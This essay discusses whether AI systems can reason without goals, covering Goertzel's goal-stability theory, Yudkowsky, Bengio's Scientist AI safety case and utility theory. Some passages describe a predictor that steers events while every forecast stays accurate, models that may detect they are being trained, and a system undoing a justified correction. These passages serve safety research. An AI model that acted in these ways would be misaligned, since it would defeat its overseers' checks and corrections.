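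Goertzel, who develops the OmegaClaw agents, believes they can possess goals because a goal they pursue pervades the long-term memory that guides how they act and modify themselves. He gives no measurements to support this, but says the mathematics is done and experiments will follow soon.

Goertzel's theory uses a "dial" that shows how far a system is from holding its goal securely, with zero as the ideal. Damage turns the dial up and repair turns it down. Suppose that each round of damage adds 2 and each round of repair then halves the reading. Starting from zero, the readings after repair are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, never passing 2. If repair could only subtract 1 each time, the reading would rise by 1 every round without limit, even though no single round looked alarming. He therefore wants a system to check how well it has recovered before it changes itself and, while it is still damaged,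 to refuse changes that it could safely make when healthy. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposed rules for the changes a system chooses to make. The new theory extends those rules to damage and forgetting.

If the same damage in this test leads to different goals depending on which repair runs first, Goertzel concludes that the system never held one definite value.

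A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the dial measures distance from the present goal, whether the cause is damage or a justified correction, so a system with a deeply rooted goal might undo the correction. The distribution that Yudkowsky wanted has the same drawback. If his AI's programmers had been wrong about joy, they would have had to find and change every belief from which the AI could rebuild the goal.

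Things can also grow back without a goal. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) studied neural cellular automata, grids of cells that all follow one learned rule and together grow a pattern. After damage, the pattern returned towards its earlier recurring state. The paper attributes this to the system's dynamics, which draw many different states back to the same one, rather than to a separate error-correcting mechanism. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) experimented on Lenia, a simulated world in which patterns move about like simple creatures. It placed a permanent 3 × 3 obstacle at each point of four creatures in turn, and recorded how long they took to recover and how badly the obstacle distorted their shape. Creatures could regain their shape while travelling in a new direction, and those that turned further took longer to recover.

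Goertzel's definition excludes these patterns if nothing in them represents a goal or makes choices, but in that case regrowth alone doesn't make something a goal. Regrowth isn't necessary for valuing something either. A woman who loses her love of music after a stroke and never regains it still loved music before. The deletion test is better understood as a measure of how firmly a system holds a goal.

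A system with Goertzel's repair rules can rebuild a missing value from the memories through which it learned that value and the judgements that gave the value force. A blank-slate system has never valued anything, so it has no such memories or judgements for the rules to use.

### Whether the value is still there

The main objection to Yudkowsky's claim is that a value spread through a system is still a value, so removing the stored numbers proves little. Suppose that in a version of RatioBot's world, every square on the right-hand edge is worth 10 and every other square is worth 0. A programmer works out the best move from each square, writes "right" next to all of them in a table, and deletes the list of values. The robot still heads for the right-hand edge because the programmer used the deleted values to choose every move in the table.

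Now suppose the programmer does the same with a RatioBot that gives every square a value of 5 and breaks ties by going right. Its table also has "right" for every square, so the two tables are identical, although one comes from a value and the other from a tie-breaking rule. Neither the missing list nor the steady movement to the right therefore shows whether anything was valued. The original robots would behave differently if someone built a wall with a gap in it. The first would head for the gap if it could reach the edge that way within ten moves, while the second would keep pushing against the wall. With only their tables, both would push against the wall.

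Yudkowsky's AI is more like the first robot with its list intact, because it works out its choices afresh. Its value lies in the link he gave it between pleasure and good. Suppose it thinks pleasure has a 60 per cent chance of being good and pain a 40 per cent chance. If a programmer swapped the two figures, it would pursue pain, so the estimates have the same function as the positive number on "maximize joy" in the other AI. Yudkowsky came close to saying this in September 2000. His design no longer had low-level goal objects, yet he wrote that thinking a goal's value ought to be 37 is equivalent to having a goal with a value of 37.

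He could still say that it matters whether the value is in a belief or in a bare number. An AI can use evidence to revise a belief about what is good, if there is any such evidence, but it can't revise a bare number this way. This affects how the AI's values could change later, but it does not mean that the AI starts with none.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed partly because they used the word "goal" differently. Bostrom meant the outcome an agent is trying to achieve, while Yudkowsky meant a separate object in the mind's design. An AI could have a goal in Bostrom's sense but not in Yudkowsky's, so both could be right about the same AI.

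Yudkowsky (2005) later gave value a larger role in thinking. In *The athymhormic AI*, he replied to a suggestion that the first useful general AI would have little motivation, and took a position similar to Russell and Wefald's. He said he did not know how to build an efficient system for estimating probabilities in the real world without using expected utility to allocate its computing power.

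## Systems that reason but pursue nothing

In September 1998 Rob Harris, another contributor to the Extropians' list, asked why anyone expected an AI to need rules to keep it in check. He wrote that an AI won't do anything spontaneously if its programmers don't make it want or need anything, and that they only have to leave out the desire to take over the world.

Yudkowsky agreed that the urges to rebel and dominate come from evolution and do not appear in a machine by themselves. But he pointed out that if an AI's design made every choice depend on a goal, an AI without wants would do nothing, "internally or externally". It would not even have the will to reason its way to a goal. He concluded that an AI needs at least one nonzero goal at the start, though it should be a justified goal that the AI could have come up with on its own. Five months later, he told Bostrom that an AI could run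 without initial goals.

Neither man considered a system that reasons only when someone asks it a question. Yudkowsky's 1996 spreadsheet works this way. When someone types 3 and 4 into two cells, a formula in another cell returns 7. Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that adding anything an AI does automatically is equivalent to "punching a goal into the architecture", which would make returning the 7 a goal. But the spreadsheet does not steer towards anything. If a column is too narrow for a number, a typical spreadsheet program fills the cell with hash marks instead of widening the column. If the user types −4 instead of 4 by mistake, the formula returns −1.

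A calculator, a theorem prover and a weather model all turn inputs into outputs, and we can define a correct output without mentioning what happens afterwards. The correct answer to 3 + 4 is 7 whether the user is adding up a grocery bill or planning a theft. Harder questions need longer calculations, but length alone does not make the right answer depend on the effects of giving it. Anyone who thinks advanced reasoning needs goals has to explain which questions create that need. The best candidates are questions where giving an answer changes the world, and questions too hard to answer without choosing what to investigate.

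### Three senses of purpose

A system can have a purpose in some sense and still pursue nothing. It may have been selected for a purpose or serve its user's purpose without having a purpose of its own. Meteorologists select a weather model for accuracy when they keep the version that makes the smallest errors. A farmer who uses the model to decide when to cut hay makes it serve her purpose. The model would have a purpose of its own only if it chose forecasts for what they would bring about, such as predicting rain to keep the farmer indoors.

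In an online discussion, *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, one participant noted that bees store honey to survive the winter but do not know that this is the reason. Another replied that even plants act to maximise their offspring, and that we can call this goal-directed without supposing that plants have minds. The first answered that a leaf in the wind would then have the goal of following its path, and that a theory cannot make predictions if it fits everything.

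The defender of the broad usage gave the example of water, which we can describe as trying to get downhill. This description correctly predicts that the water will be lower later, but it fails at a dam. Water collects behind the dam, whereas a hiker who wanted to reach the valley might climb a little to get around it. Like the water, the spreadsheet with the narrow column does not work around its obstacle.

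### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI, the most developed current proposal for a powerful AI without goals. Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect to explain the data and gives each theory a probability. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true.

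Suppose two theories about a river explain past floods equally well, but one gives a 90 per cent chance of a flood this spring and the other gives 30 per cent. The inference machine averages the two probabilities to get 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. One of Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents would look for an observation that could tell the two theories apart. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account of the design by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, says that Scientist AI would not look for one, because it has no drive to resolve the uncertainty.

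Bengio and his co-authors think that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning ways to act on the world. They want to keep the intelligence, eliminate the goal-directedness and reduce the affordances to giving probabilities. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. One of their examples is a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. Suppose 30 out of every 100 X-rays of a certain type show a fracture. With a standard training objective, the program does best by reporting a 30 per cent chance of a fracture. If the designer makes fractures count double, it does best by reporting 60/(60 + 70), or about 46 per cent. Bengio and his co-authors count the second program as having a preference. Their definition is cautious, because it includes this program even though it would report 46 per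 cent whatever doctors did with the number, and so has no purpose of its own in the sense above.

#### Why its designers expect no goals

In reinforcement learning, a system can get more reward by changing the world. Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed set of data. Training would change only its parameters and would not score an answer by anything that happened after the system gave it.

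The designers also want every question to have a single correct probability, given the data and the system's starting assumptions. A system that always gave this probability could not choose a different answer for the effects that answer would have. The exception is a question that assumes something impossible. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X, so if X has a probability of zero, the result is 0/0 and any number fits. The designers therefore want to screen out contradictory questions.

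Scientist AI would also keep no memory between questions, because Bengio and his co-authors think an agent needs some lasting record of its goal. This offers less protection than it seems to, because the fixed program can itself contain the goal. A chess program, for example, can choose each move without remembering earlier ones and still play to win.

Finally, the world model assigns shorter theories a higher initial probability. Adding 10 bits of hidden instructions to a theory divides its initial probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This makes a hidden agenda less likely only if the extra instructions do not also help explain the data.

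People write to persuade, sell and deceive, so a system that learns to imitate their writing may also pick up their aims. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a remedy called contextualization, which records a claim as something that a particular source said. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model might start repeating them. Scientist AI would instead learn more about the people who made the claims, and would treat the shape of the Earth as a separate question.

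Someone could ask such a system whether any goal has value. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, say that it would not be guaranteed to reach the moral truth, even if there is one. Suppose it answered that there is a 0.7 probability that some goal has value. Given that answer, Yudkowsky's interim goal system would start searching for the goal, while Scientist AI would do nothing more until someone asked another question.

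### What the 2026 safety case proves

The 2026 paper tries to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The designers specify a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers would raise the odds of that harm by more than a set limit, even with a safety check that withholds risky answers.

The proof sorts all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the settings are random. Let C be the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at any stage of training,

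P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a thousand. The proof is short, and the argument depends on whether R and C are actually small. The authors admit that neither can be calculated directly in practice.

They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. They expect R to be small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the system checks a mental-health chatbot's replies and causes the harm only if it wrongly approves 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of predictors make each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

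The paper offers this figure only to give a sense of scale, and its theorem does not assume independence. But a single flaw that made a predictor underrate every risk from the chatbot could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once. The paper argues that such broad errors tend to put a predictor in a different band, but the problem remains because R is the largest share in *any* band.

Bengio and colleagues also propose a way to test their claim that R is small. Researchers could train many predictors from random starting points and search for dangerous ones with similar levels of error. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not establish it.

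Progress so far is mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualization but doesn't give a finished algorithm, and it leaves empirical validation to future work. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit where Bengio leads the research, describes the result in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that rests on assumptions. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale.

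In published experiments on existing language models, LawZero researchers masked some of a model's internal activity, or added noise to it, while the model processed one sentence. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used this kind of masking in training, so the researchers suggest that a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. That possibility is a reason to check that a predictor behaves the same way outside training, but the results are no evidence about whether Scientist AI would work.

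### Language models as simulators

Language models may already show that a system can reason about goals without having them. Developers first train them to predict how human text continues. On one view, this produces a simulator, which can depict a character who wants something without wanting it itself, as a novelist can write a convincing murderer.

Suppose a model continues a story in which a thief plans to rob a museum and a detective plans to stop her. It may write clever moves for both, but their goals conflict, so it can't be pursuing both. If thieves escape in 30 per cent of such stories, the thief will escape in about 30 per cent of an accurate model's continuations, but a model that shared her goal would write her escape more often.

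Bengio and colleagues agree that a model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed. But as Fornasiere and colleagues point out, it often behaves like an agent when the text sets a goal, because it imitates humans and humans are agents. If the model were writing the moves of a thief in a story and someone ran its text as commands on a bank's computers, those commands could transfer real money, even though the goal belonged to a character.

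Developers also usually train models further by rewarding answers that human evaluators like. This selects answers for their effect on a person, and Bengio and his co-authors think it typically makes models goal-directed. The simulator view therefore fits a model best before this stage. Tests are needed to determine whether today's assistants have preferences of their own.

A language model writes what the thief says next, whereas Scientist AI would estimate the probability that she will come in through the roof. Its designers prefer estimating probabilities because a system that imitates people may also imitate their drive for self-preservation.

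### Forecasts that affect their own truth

Even a system that only makes predictions can change the world through the people who believe them. Suppose a trusted system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below 50 per cent, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If it is 50 per cent or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance rises to 99 per cent. A forecast of either 10 per cent or 99 per cent would therefore be exactly right if published.

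Suppose the system gets more reward the smaller its squared error is. When a forecast equals the true chance p, its average squared error is p × (1 − p), which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the low forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the high one. The system will learn to forecast 99 per cent and cause the failure, because a nearly certain failure is easier to predict than a likely survival. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then plays badly for Brazil to make sure of it.

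Scientist AI would not get this reward, because its training ends before anyone acts on its answers. Later events could be included in a future version's training data, but only as facts to explain. This removes the incentive to ruin the bank but does not settle which of the two correct forecasts to publish.

The designers' solution is to ask the predictor what would happen if it gave each possible answer. It would predict a 10 per cent chance of the bank failing after any forecast below 50 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance otherwise. A separate program then chooses between 10 and 99 per cent, the two forecasts that would match the risk after publication. Fornasiere and co-authors suggest choosing without regard to the consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the one closest to even odds, the program will publish 10 per cent. But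 if the bank had a 2 per cent chance of failing when depositors stayed calm and a 95 per cent chance when they panicked, the same rule would select 95 per cent, and the bank would probably fail.

The 2026 paper also allows the program to choose the forecast with the lower predicted harm, as long as people can inspect the rule. In this case, the program chooses 2 per cent. But the people who set up the program first have to decide that bank failures are harmful, so the value comes from them.

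*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) considers a different remedy, using Covid-19 as an example. A forecast of many cases may lead governments to impose social distancing, which then keeps cases low. A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving one forecast for what will happen with distancing and another for what will happen without it. If the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision, each of these has one correct answer, whatever the forecaster publishes. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home, the correct answers again depend on what the forecaster publishes.

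In some cases almost any forecast can come true. Bengio and colleagues imagine a marker that moves one step left or right along a line at each turn. If a predictor forecasts a probability between 25 and 75 per cent that the marker will move right, that becomes the actual probability. The predictor could steer the marker to +10 by forecasting 75 per cent whenever it was to the left of +10 and 25 per cent whenever it was to the right. Every forecast would be accurate, so checking accuracy would not reveal the steering.

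The authors propose a test of symmetry. If left and right are otherwise alike, a disinterested predictor should give the same chance of moving right at +5 as of moving left at −5. The predictor that steers to +10 fails because it gives a 75 per cent chance of moving right at both places. But they acknowledge that a predictor that steers to 0 passes, because it treats the two sides alike. They require this symmetry only of the training process, since a predictor that starts with random settings will almost certainly lack it. An individual predictor could therefore still lean one way by accident.

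### Choosing what to investigate

A system can't examine every explanation of a difficult problem, so it has to choose which ones to examine. One participant in the discussion about AI goals argued that an intelligence without goals could not even try to foresee questions and prepare answers. That seems right, but a system can be good at answering questions without preparing for them.

It is harder for a system to avoid selecting explanations after a question arrives. A computation usually gets its value from the decision it serves, and here the user supplies the question. In Scientist AI, a separate component called the generator proposes explanations and lines of argument, and the predictor estimates how likely they are to be true. Fornasiere and co-authors think only the predictor needs to be neutral. They compare the design to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy checker makes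 good use of a powerful but untrusted prover.

This works well for proofs, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who suggested it, but estimating a probability also requires considering the alternatives. In the river example, a generator that proposed only the theory that gives a flood a 30 per cent chance would lower the answer from 60 to 30 per cent without making a false statement. Training partly guards against this by penalizing inconsistencies among the predictor's probabilities, including those it gives to the generator's explanations. A biased selection could still distort the answer where the predictor has no good estimate of its own.

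Scientific research also requires experiments, so the 2025 proposal adds a component that suggests them for people to carry out. It is more likely to suggest experiments that would reduce uncertainty about which theory is right, which is much the same preference for information that Orseau's agents have. The designers recognize that this component might tamper with its sources of information, and propose ruling out in advance any experiments that would do so. Even if the predictor has no goals, a complete system for doing science would contain something close to a goal.

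### Turning a predictor into an agent

A user could also supply the goal. Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some aim, carry out the answer, and include the results in the next question. A candidate for a town council might ask what a skilled campaigner would do next, follow that advice, report the new polling figures and ask again. If she automated these steps, the predictor and the program around it would together pursue her election.

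Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version could refuse questions about how agents behave. But the candidate can avoid mentioning an agent by asking, "If I do this, how likely am I to win?" about every option and taking the one with the highest probability. With 20 options at each of three steps, she would need 20³ = 8,000 questions, which a computer could ask automatically. Armstrong's argument for the orthogonality thesis used an oracle in the same way.

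The designers' main defence is a safety check by the predictor. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance of success, and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system withholds the answer. A check like this could stop many dangerous projects, but it would allow the election campaign because the campaign is harmless. It limits which goals people can pursue with the predictor but does not prevent them from building an agent.

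*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, objects that the proposal does not address what would happen if it succeeded, and would run into the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI. The designers accept part of this. Their 2026 safety case covers neither misuse nor agents built on top of the predictor, and LawZero says it is now researching such agents. None of this shows that the predictor has goals, since a tool can help someone pursue a goal without having one itself.

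### Omohundro's argument for explicit goals

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) gave a reason to expect that capable systems will not remain without clear goals. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", or tendencies that appear unless someone counteracts them. One such drive is to clarify their goals and represent them as a utility function.

*The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a talk from Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a chess program that should also play checkers and has to decide between them. To choose correctly, the program sometimes needs to know how much more one game is worth than the other, not just which is worth more. If a game of chess is worth 3 and a game of checkers 2, the program should choose chess when it has time for only one game. But if it could play two games of checkers in the time that one game of chess takes,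 it should choose checkers, because 4 is more than 3.

Omohundro also argued that a system that redesigns itself will want to write its goals down, because later changes are unlikely to preserve goals that are only implicit in a complicated program. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a system needs a precise model of its utility function to redesign itself well.

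Omohundro's argument begins with systems that seek goals, although he wrote of systems "of any design". It explains why a system that already wants to play chess and checkers might want to know how much it values each. It doesn't apply to a spreadsheet, which has no goals to write down or preserve. The person who started the online discussion similarly objected that a program without an explicit goal, which just happens to make decisions we find intelligent, has no particular reason to keep its goals stable.

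Another participant pointed out that chess programs beat every human without showing any of these drives, and argued that they wouldn't show them even with infinite computing power. Omohundro's defenders replied that such programs can't represent anything beyond the board, and that a more general intelligence might behave differently. This is a fair reply for a general system trying to win at chess, but it gives no reason to expect these drives in a general system that only estimates who will win.

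In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found Omohundro's arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to make them more precise. A more precise version of the arguments would still not apply to systems without goals.

Systems without goals may still become rare for commercial reasons. Bengio and his co-authors argue that competition between companies and between countries favours AIs that act more autonomously. If customers pay more for a system that rebooks a cancelled flight than for one that estimates the chance of a cancellation, companies have a reason to add goals to systems that could reason without them.

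## What a negative value for a goal means

Sullivan asked in 1996 what a negative value means for a goal, and Yudkowsky answered in one line that a negative goal is something to avoid. For example, a company that builds a system to rebook cancelled flights will want it to prevent some outcomes, such as a family spending the night on an airport floor, as well as to bring others about. The system could avoid that outcome because it has a value of −300, or pursue the opposite outcome because that has a value of 300, and it is not obvious that the two approaches differ.

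There is little difference if the second goal is the exact opposite of the first. The family either sleeps on the floor or does not, so any plan that makes one less likely makes the other more likely by the same amount. The difference is larger if the designer chooses a more attractive opposite, such as a night in a good hotel. A system with that goal would gain nothing by sending the family to stay with friends, even though that would also keep them off the floor. The exact opposite of a bad outcome usually covers many situations with little else in common, in this case the hotel, the friends' flat, the night train home and a holiday that the family never began. A goal of avoiding something therefore gives a planner less guidance about what to aim for.

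### Two minus signs in one program

In Yudkowsky's Goal class, embarrassment has a value of −300 because the person dislikes it. Dressing properly makes embarrassment less likely, so the link between them is also negative, at −0.74. Multiplying the two numbers gives the 222 points that dressing properly gains from avoiding embarrassment.

A weight of −0.74 makes sense as a difference between two probabilities, though it can't itself be a probability. Suppose a man has an 80 per cent chance of embarrassment in a dirty shirt and a 6 per cent chance in a clean one. Putting on the clean shirt changes the chance by 0.06 − 0.80 = −0.74.

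On this reading, he can replace embarrassment with its exact opposite, avoiding embarrassment. The clean shirt raises his chance of avoiding embarrassment from 0.20 to 0.94, a change of +0.74. If avoiding embarrassment is worth 300, the shirt gains 300 × 0.74 = 222 points, as before. The value and the change in probability are now both positive, and he still puts on the clean shirt.

An action can have a negative value because it makes something bad more likely or something good less likely. Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, gives an example of the second case. Someone wins a lottery, but because of a computer glitch she never finds out and never receives the prize. She feels no pain or disappointment, but the glitch is still bad for her if the prize would have given her pleasure.

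Broome used this example against Epicurus, who argued that death is nothing to us because all good and evil consists in sensation and the dead have none. Broome replied that even if Epicurus was right about sensation, death is bad for people when it deprives them of pleasures they would otherwise have had. In the Goal class, a positive value for pleasure and a minus sign on the link from death to pleasure would be enough to represent this, so death would not need a negative number of its own.

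New facts can reverse the sign of a link. Suppose the man takes a job where everyone wears torn jeans, and a pressed shirt now raises his chance of embarrassment from 0.1 to 0.6. The shirt's contribution becomes −300 × 0.5 = −150, although he dislikes embarrassment as much as before. If he became a clown and wanted people to laugh at him, the value of embarrassment might change sign instead, and he would have a reason to dress badly at his old job.

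### Adding 300 to every outcome

In expected-utility theory, a minus sign on an outcome's utility has no meaning by itself. Suppose the worst of three outcomes has a utility of −300, the middle one 0 and the best 700. A system can take the middle outcome for certain or gamble between the best and the worst. The table shows the effect of adding 300 to all three utilities.

| Option | Original expected utility | After adding 300 |
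|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome for certain | 0 | 300 |
| 20% chance of the best, 80% of the worst | −100 | 200 |
| 30% chance of the best, 70% of the worst | 0 | 300 |
| 40% chance of the best, 60% of the worst | 100 | 400 |

Every option gains exactly 300, so the system still refuses the first gamble, ties on the second and accepts the third. This holds for any gamble, because the probabilities of its outcomes add up to 1:

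Σ P(O) × (U(O) + 300) = Σ P(O) × U(O) + 300

The second gamble also shows how theorists can measure utility. If someone is indifferent between the middle outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the best, the middle outcome must lie three tenths of the way from the worst to the best. The person's choices determine this position, but whoever writes down the scale can choose the numbers for the two ends, so the worst outcome could be −300, 0 or five million.

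The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls such a scale an interval scale. People can use it to compare differences but not ratios. The Celsius scale is an example. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and 0°C does not mean there is no heat.

A system should choose an outcome with a utility of −300 if the only alternative has a utility of −900. An outcome with negative utility is "something to be avoided" only when a better one is available.

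### When the zero point matters

The Goal class differs from the table above, where each number belongs to a complete outcome and exactly one outcome occurs. A life can contain both reproduction and embarrassment, or neither, so adding 300 to the value of each basic goal adds 600 to some lives and nothing to others. Reproduction would then be worth 700 and embarrassment 0. Dressing properly would be worth 700 × 0.32 = 224 instead of 350, and avoiding embarrassment would no longer contribute to it.

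The same thing happens when a system receives value at every step and can decide how many steps to take. Suppose a robot in a maze gets 1 point for reaching the exit and loses 0.1 for each step. Its designer adds 0.2 to every step to avoid negative numbers.

| Route to the exit | −0.1 per step | +0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 steps | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The robot now prefers the long route to the short one. It may not even leave, since wandering for 14 steps is worth 1.4, more than taking the short route out. The order of the routes would have stayed the same if the designer had added 0.2 to each complete route. It would also have stayed the same if every route took ten steps, because each would have gained 2 points. But when the number of steps can vary, the sign of the step reward determines whether the robot has a reason to hurry or to linger. Similarly, if the *Breakout*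 agent had lost a point for every moment alive instead of earning one, its best strategy would have been to lose the game as quickly as possible.

#### Comparing an action with doing nothing

The robot might also be able to switch itself off at the start, which has a value of 0. If each step costs 0.1, the short route is worth 0.7 and the robot should set out. If each step costs 0.5, the short route is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the robot should switch itself off. The minus sign is informative here because the robot has an alternative worth exactly 0.

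A program that assumes doing nothing has a value of zero can make serious mistakes if that assumption is false. Suppose a program gives penicillin whenever doing so has a positive expected utility. On the original scale, giving the drug to the sister is worth 0.9, so the program gives it. If the programmer subtracts 1 from both utilities, so that recovery is worth 0 and death −1, giving the drug is worth −0.1. The program then withholds it, which cuts the sister's chance of living from 0.9 to 0.3. Withholding is worth −0.7 on this scale, so the program should have compared −0.1 with −0.7 rather than zero. On either scale, giving the drug is worth 0.6 more than withholding it.

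In ordinary speech people usually make the right comparison without mentioning it. Broome's example is "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew", which means that forgetting it would have been worse. He thinks goodness always reduces to betterness in this way, so if you knew, for any two things, whether one was better and which, you would know everything about which things are good. Width is different, because an electron has a width of exactly zero, and knowing only that it is narrower than everything else would not tell you that.

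Broome notes that the obvious comparison for a statement about the world is with the opposite statement. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of decision theory, made this exact by setting zero at the value of a statement that must be true, such as "the sister will recover or she won't". That value is the average over the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose her recovery is worth 1 and her death 0 before the zero is moved. If she has a 0.9 chance of recovering, the average is 0.9, so relative to it her recovery is worth +0.1 and her death −0.9. If her chance is only 0.3, recovery is worth +0.7 and death −0.3. Recovery is good and death is bad in both cases, but the amounts depend on what people expected.

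#### Comparing a life with no life

The right comparison is harder to find for a whole life. To call a life good may mean that it is better for the person to go on living than to die now. It may also mean that it is better for the life to happen than for the person never to have existed. Broome argues that this second meaning can't be better *for the person*, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. The comparison is between a world with her in it and a world without her.

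Broome distinguishes a person's wellbeing from the goodness of their life. Wellbeing is zero in an "empty" life, which contains nothing good or bad, such as the life of someone who is unconscious from beginning to end. We might still reasonably think it would have been better if this person had never lived, so the goodness of an empty life isn't necessarily zero. It depends on how the world with that life compares with the world without it.

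The choice of zero matters when comparing populations of different sizes. According to *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*, Broome argued in his later book *Weighing Lives* that adding a life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above some vague positive level. A simplified version subtracts this neutral level from each person's wellbeing and adds up the results. With a neutral level of 0, ten people at 50 each total 500, while a thousand people at 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, total 1,000. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. With a neutral level of 5, the ten people total 450 and the thousand total −4,000.

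The higher neutral level of 5 also has a disturbing result. Adding ten people with a wellbeing of 2 now counts as 10 × (2 − 5) = −30, while adding one person in misery, at −10, counts as −15. It would therefore be better to add the miserable person, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. Bykvist (2007) argued that Broome should have set the neutral level at a life that is neutral for the person living it, and that the repugnant conclusion is less bad than the sadistic one. This is the maze problem with people in place of steps. If every option contained the same number of people, moving the neutral level would change every total equally and leave the ranking of the options unchanged.

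### How people treat losses

People also seem to give the zero point a role that it does not have in expected-utility theory. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, describes how people choose when outcomes are uncertain, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia it needs a natural zero. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion.

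For example, suppose that losses count exactly twice as much as gains, and that a woman with £1,000 can bet on a coin toss that will leave her with £1,110 or £900. If she measures from £1,000, the bet offers a gain of £110 or a loss of £100, which she counts as £200. The bet is worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 200 = −45 to her, so she refuses. If she already thinks of £100 as lost and measures from £900, the bet offers a gain of £210 or nothing. That is worth 105 to her, more than the certain gain of £100 she would get by refusing, so she accepts.

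The final amounts of money are the same in both cases, so if she maximized their expected utility, she would make the same choice wherever she put the zero. For a loss-averse person, a minus sign therefore does more than show which of two outcomes is better. A designer who wanted a machine's choices to depend only on outcomes would have a reason not to copy loss aversion.

Psychologists distinguish approach goals, such as passing an exam, from avoidance goals, such as not failing it. Both describe the same result, so an ideal decision-maker would treat them alike. But pursuing a result can take different planning from avoiding one. A cook who wants to serve a good dinner can stop looking once she finds one good recipe. If she wants to avoid poisoning her guests, she has to consider every ingredient, because a single bad one is enough to poison them. This difference comes from the search,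 so it would remain even if she weighed gains and losses equally.

### Defining good and bad by what is better

Since the numbers can move, one could try to define good and bad using only the relation "better than". In *The Fundamental Value Universal* (1919), the American philosopher Albert Brogan defined something as good if its existence is better than its non-existence, and bad if its non-existence is better. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright later similarly defined what is good for a particular person as whatever that person prefers to its opposite.

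*Dobro i zło w świetle logiki preferencji* ("Good and Evil in the Light of the Logic of Preference") describes an awkward case for von Wright's definition. A condemned man can choose only between hanging and death after torture. He prefers hanging, so by the definition hanging is good for him. If he has a toothache on his last morning, the toothache is bad, because he would prefer not to have it. But he would much rather have a toothache than hang, so the bad thing is better than the good one.

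Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa avoided this in 1966 by adding a neutral standard. Zimmerman (1983), in *Evaluatively Incomplete States of Affairs*, sets out their definitions, which concern the value of a state in itself, apart from its consequences. The main ones are:

- A state is indifferent if it is neither better nor worse than its negation.
- A state is good if it is better than some indifferent state.
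- A state is bad if some indifferent state is better than it.

For example, the number of stars is either even or odd, and neither seems better than the other, so the number being even is an indifferent state. Hanging is worse than an indifferent state, so it is bad even when the only alternative is torture. A toothache is also bad, but less so than hanging.

The definitions also hold if the same amount is added to every value. For example, if the number of stars being even (an indifferent state) has a value of 0 and embarrassment has a value of −300, adding 300 to both gives 300 and 0. Embarrassment is still bad because it is still worse than an indifferent state, even though its value is no longer negative.

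Any indifferent state can serve as the standard, because no indifferent state is better than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes a proof of this by the Swedish philosopher Sören Halldén. He assumed that if p is better than q, the absence of q is better than the absence of p. Suppose that p is better than q, but both are indifferent, meaning that each has the same value as its absence. Then the absence of q is better than the absence of p, so q is better than p, which contradicts the starting point.

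#### What an absence is worth

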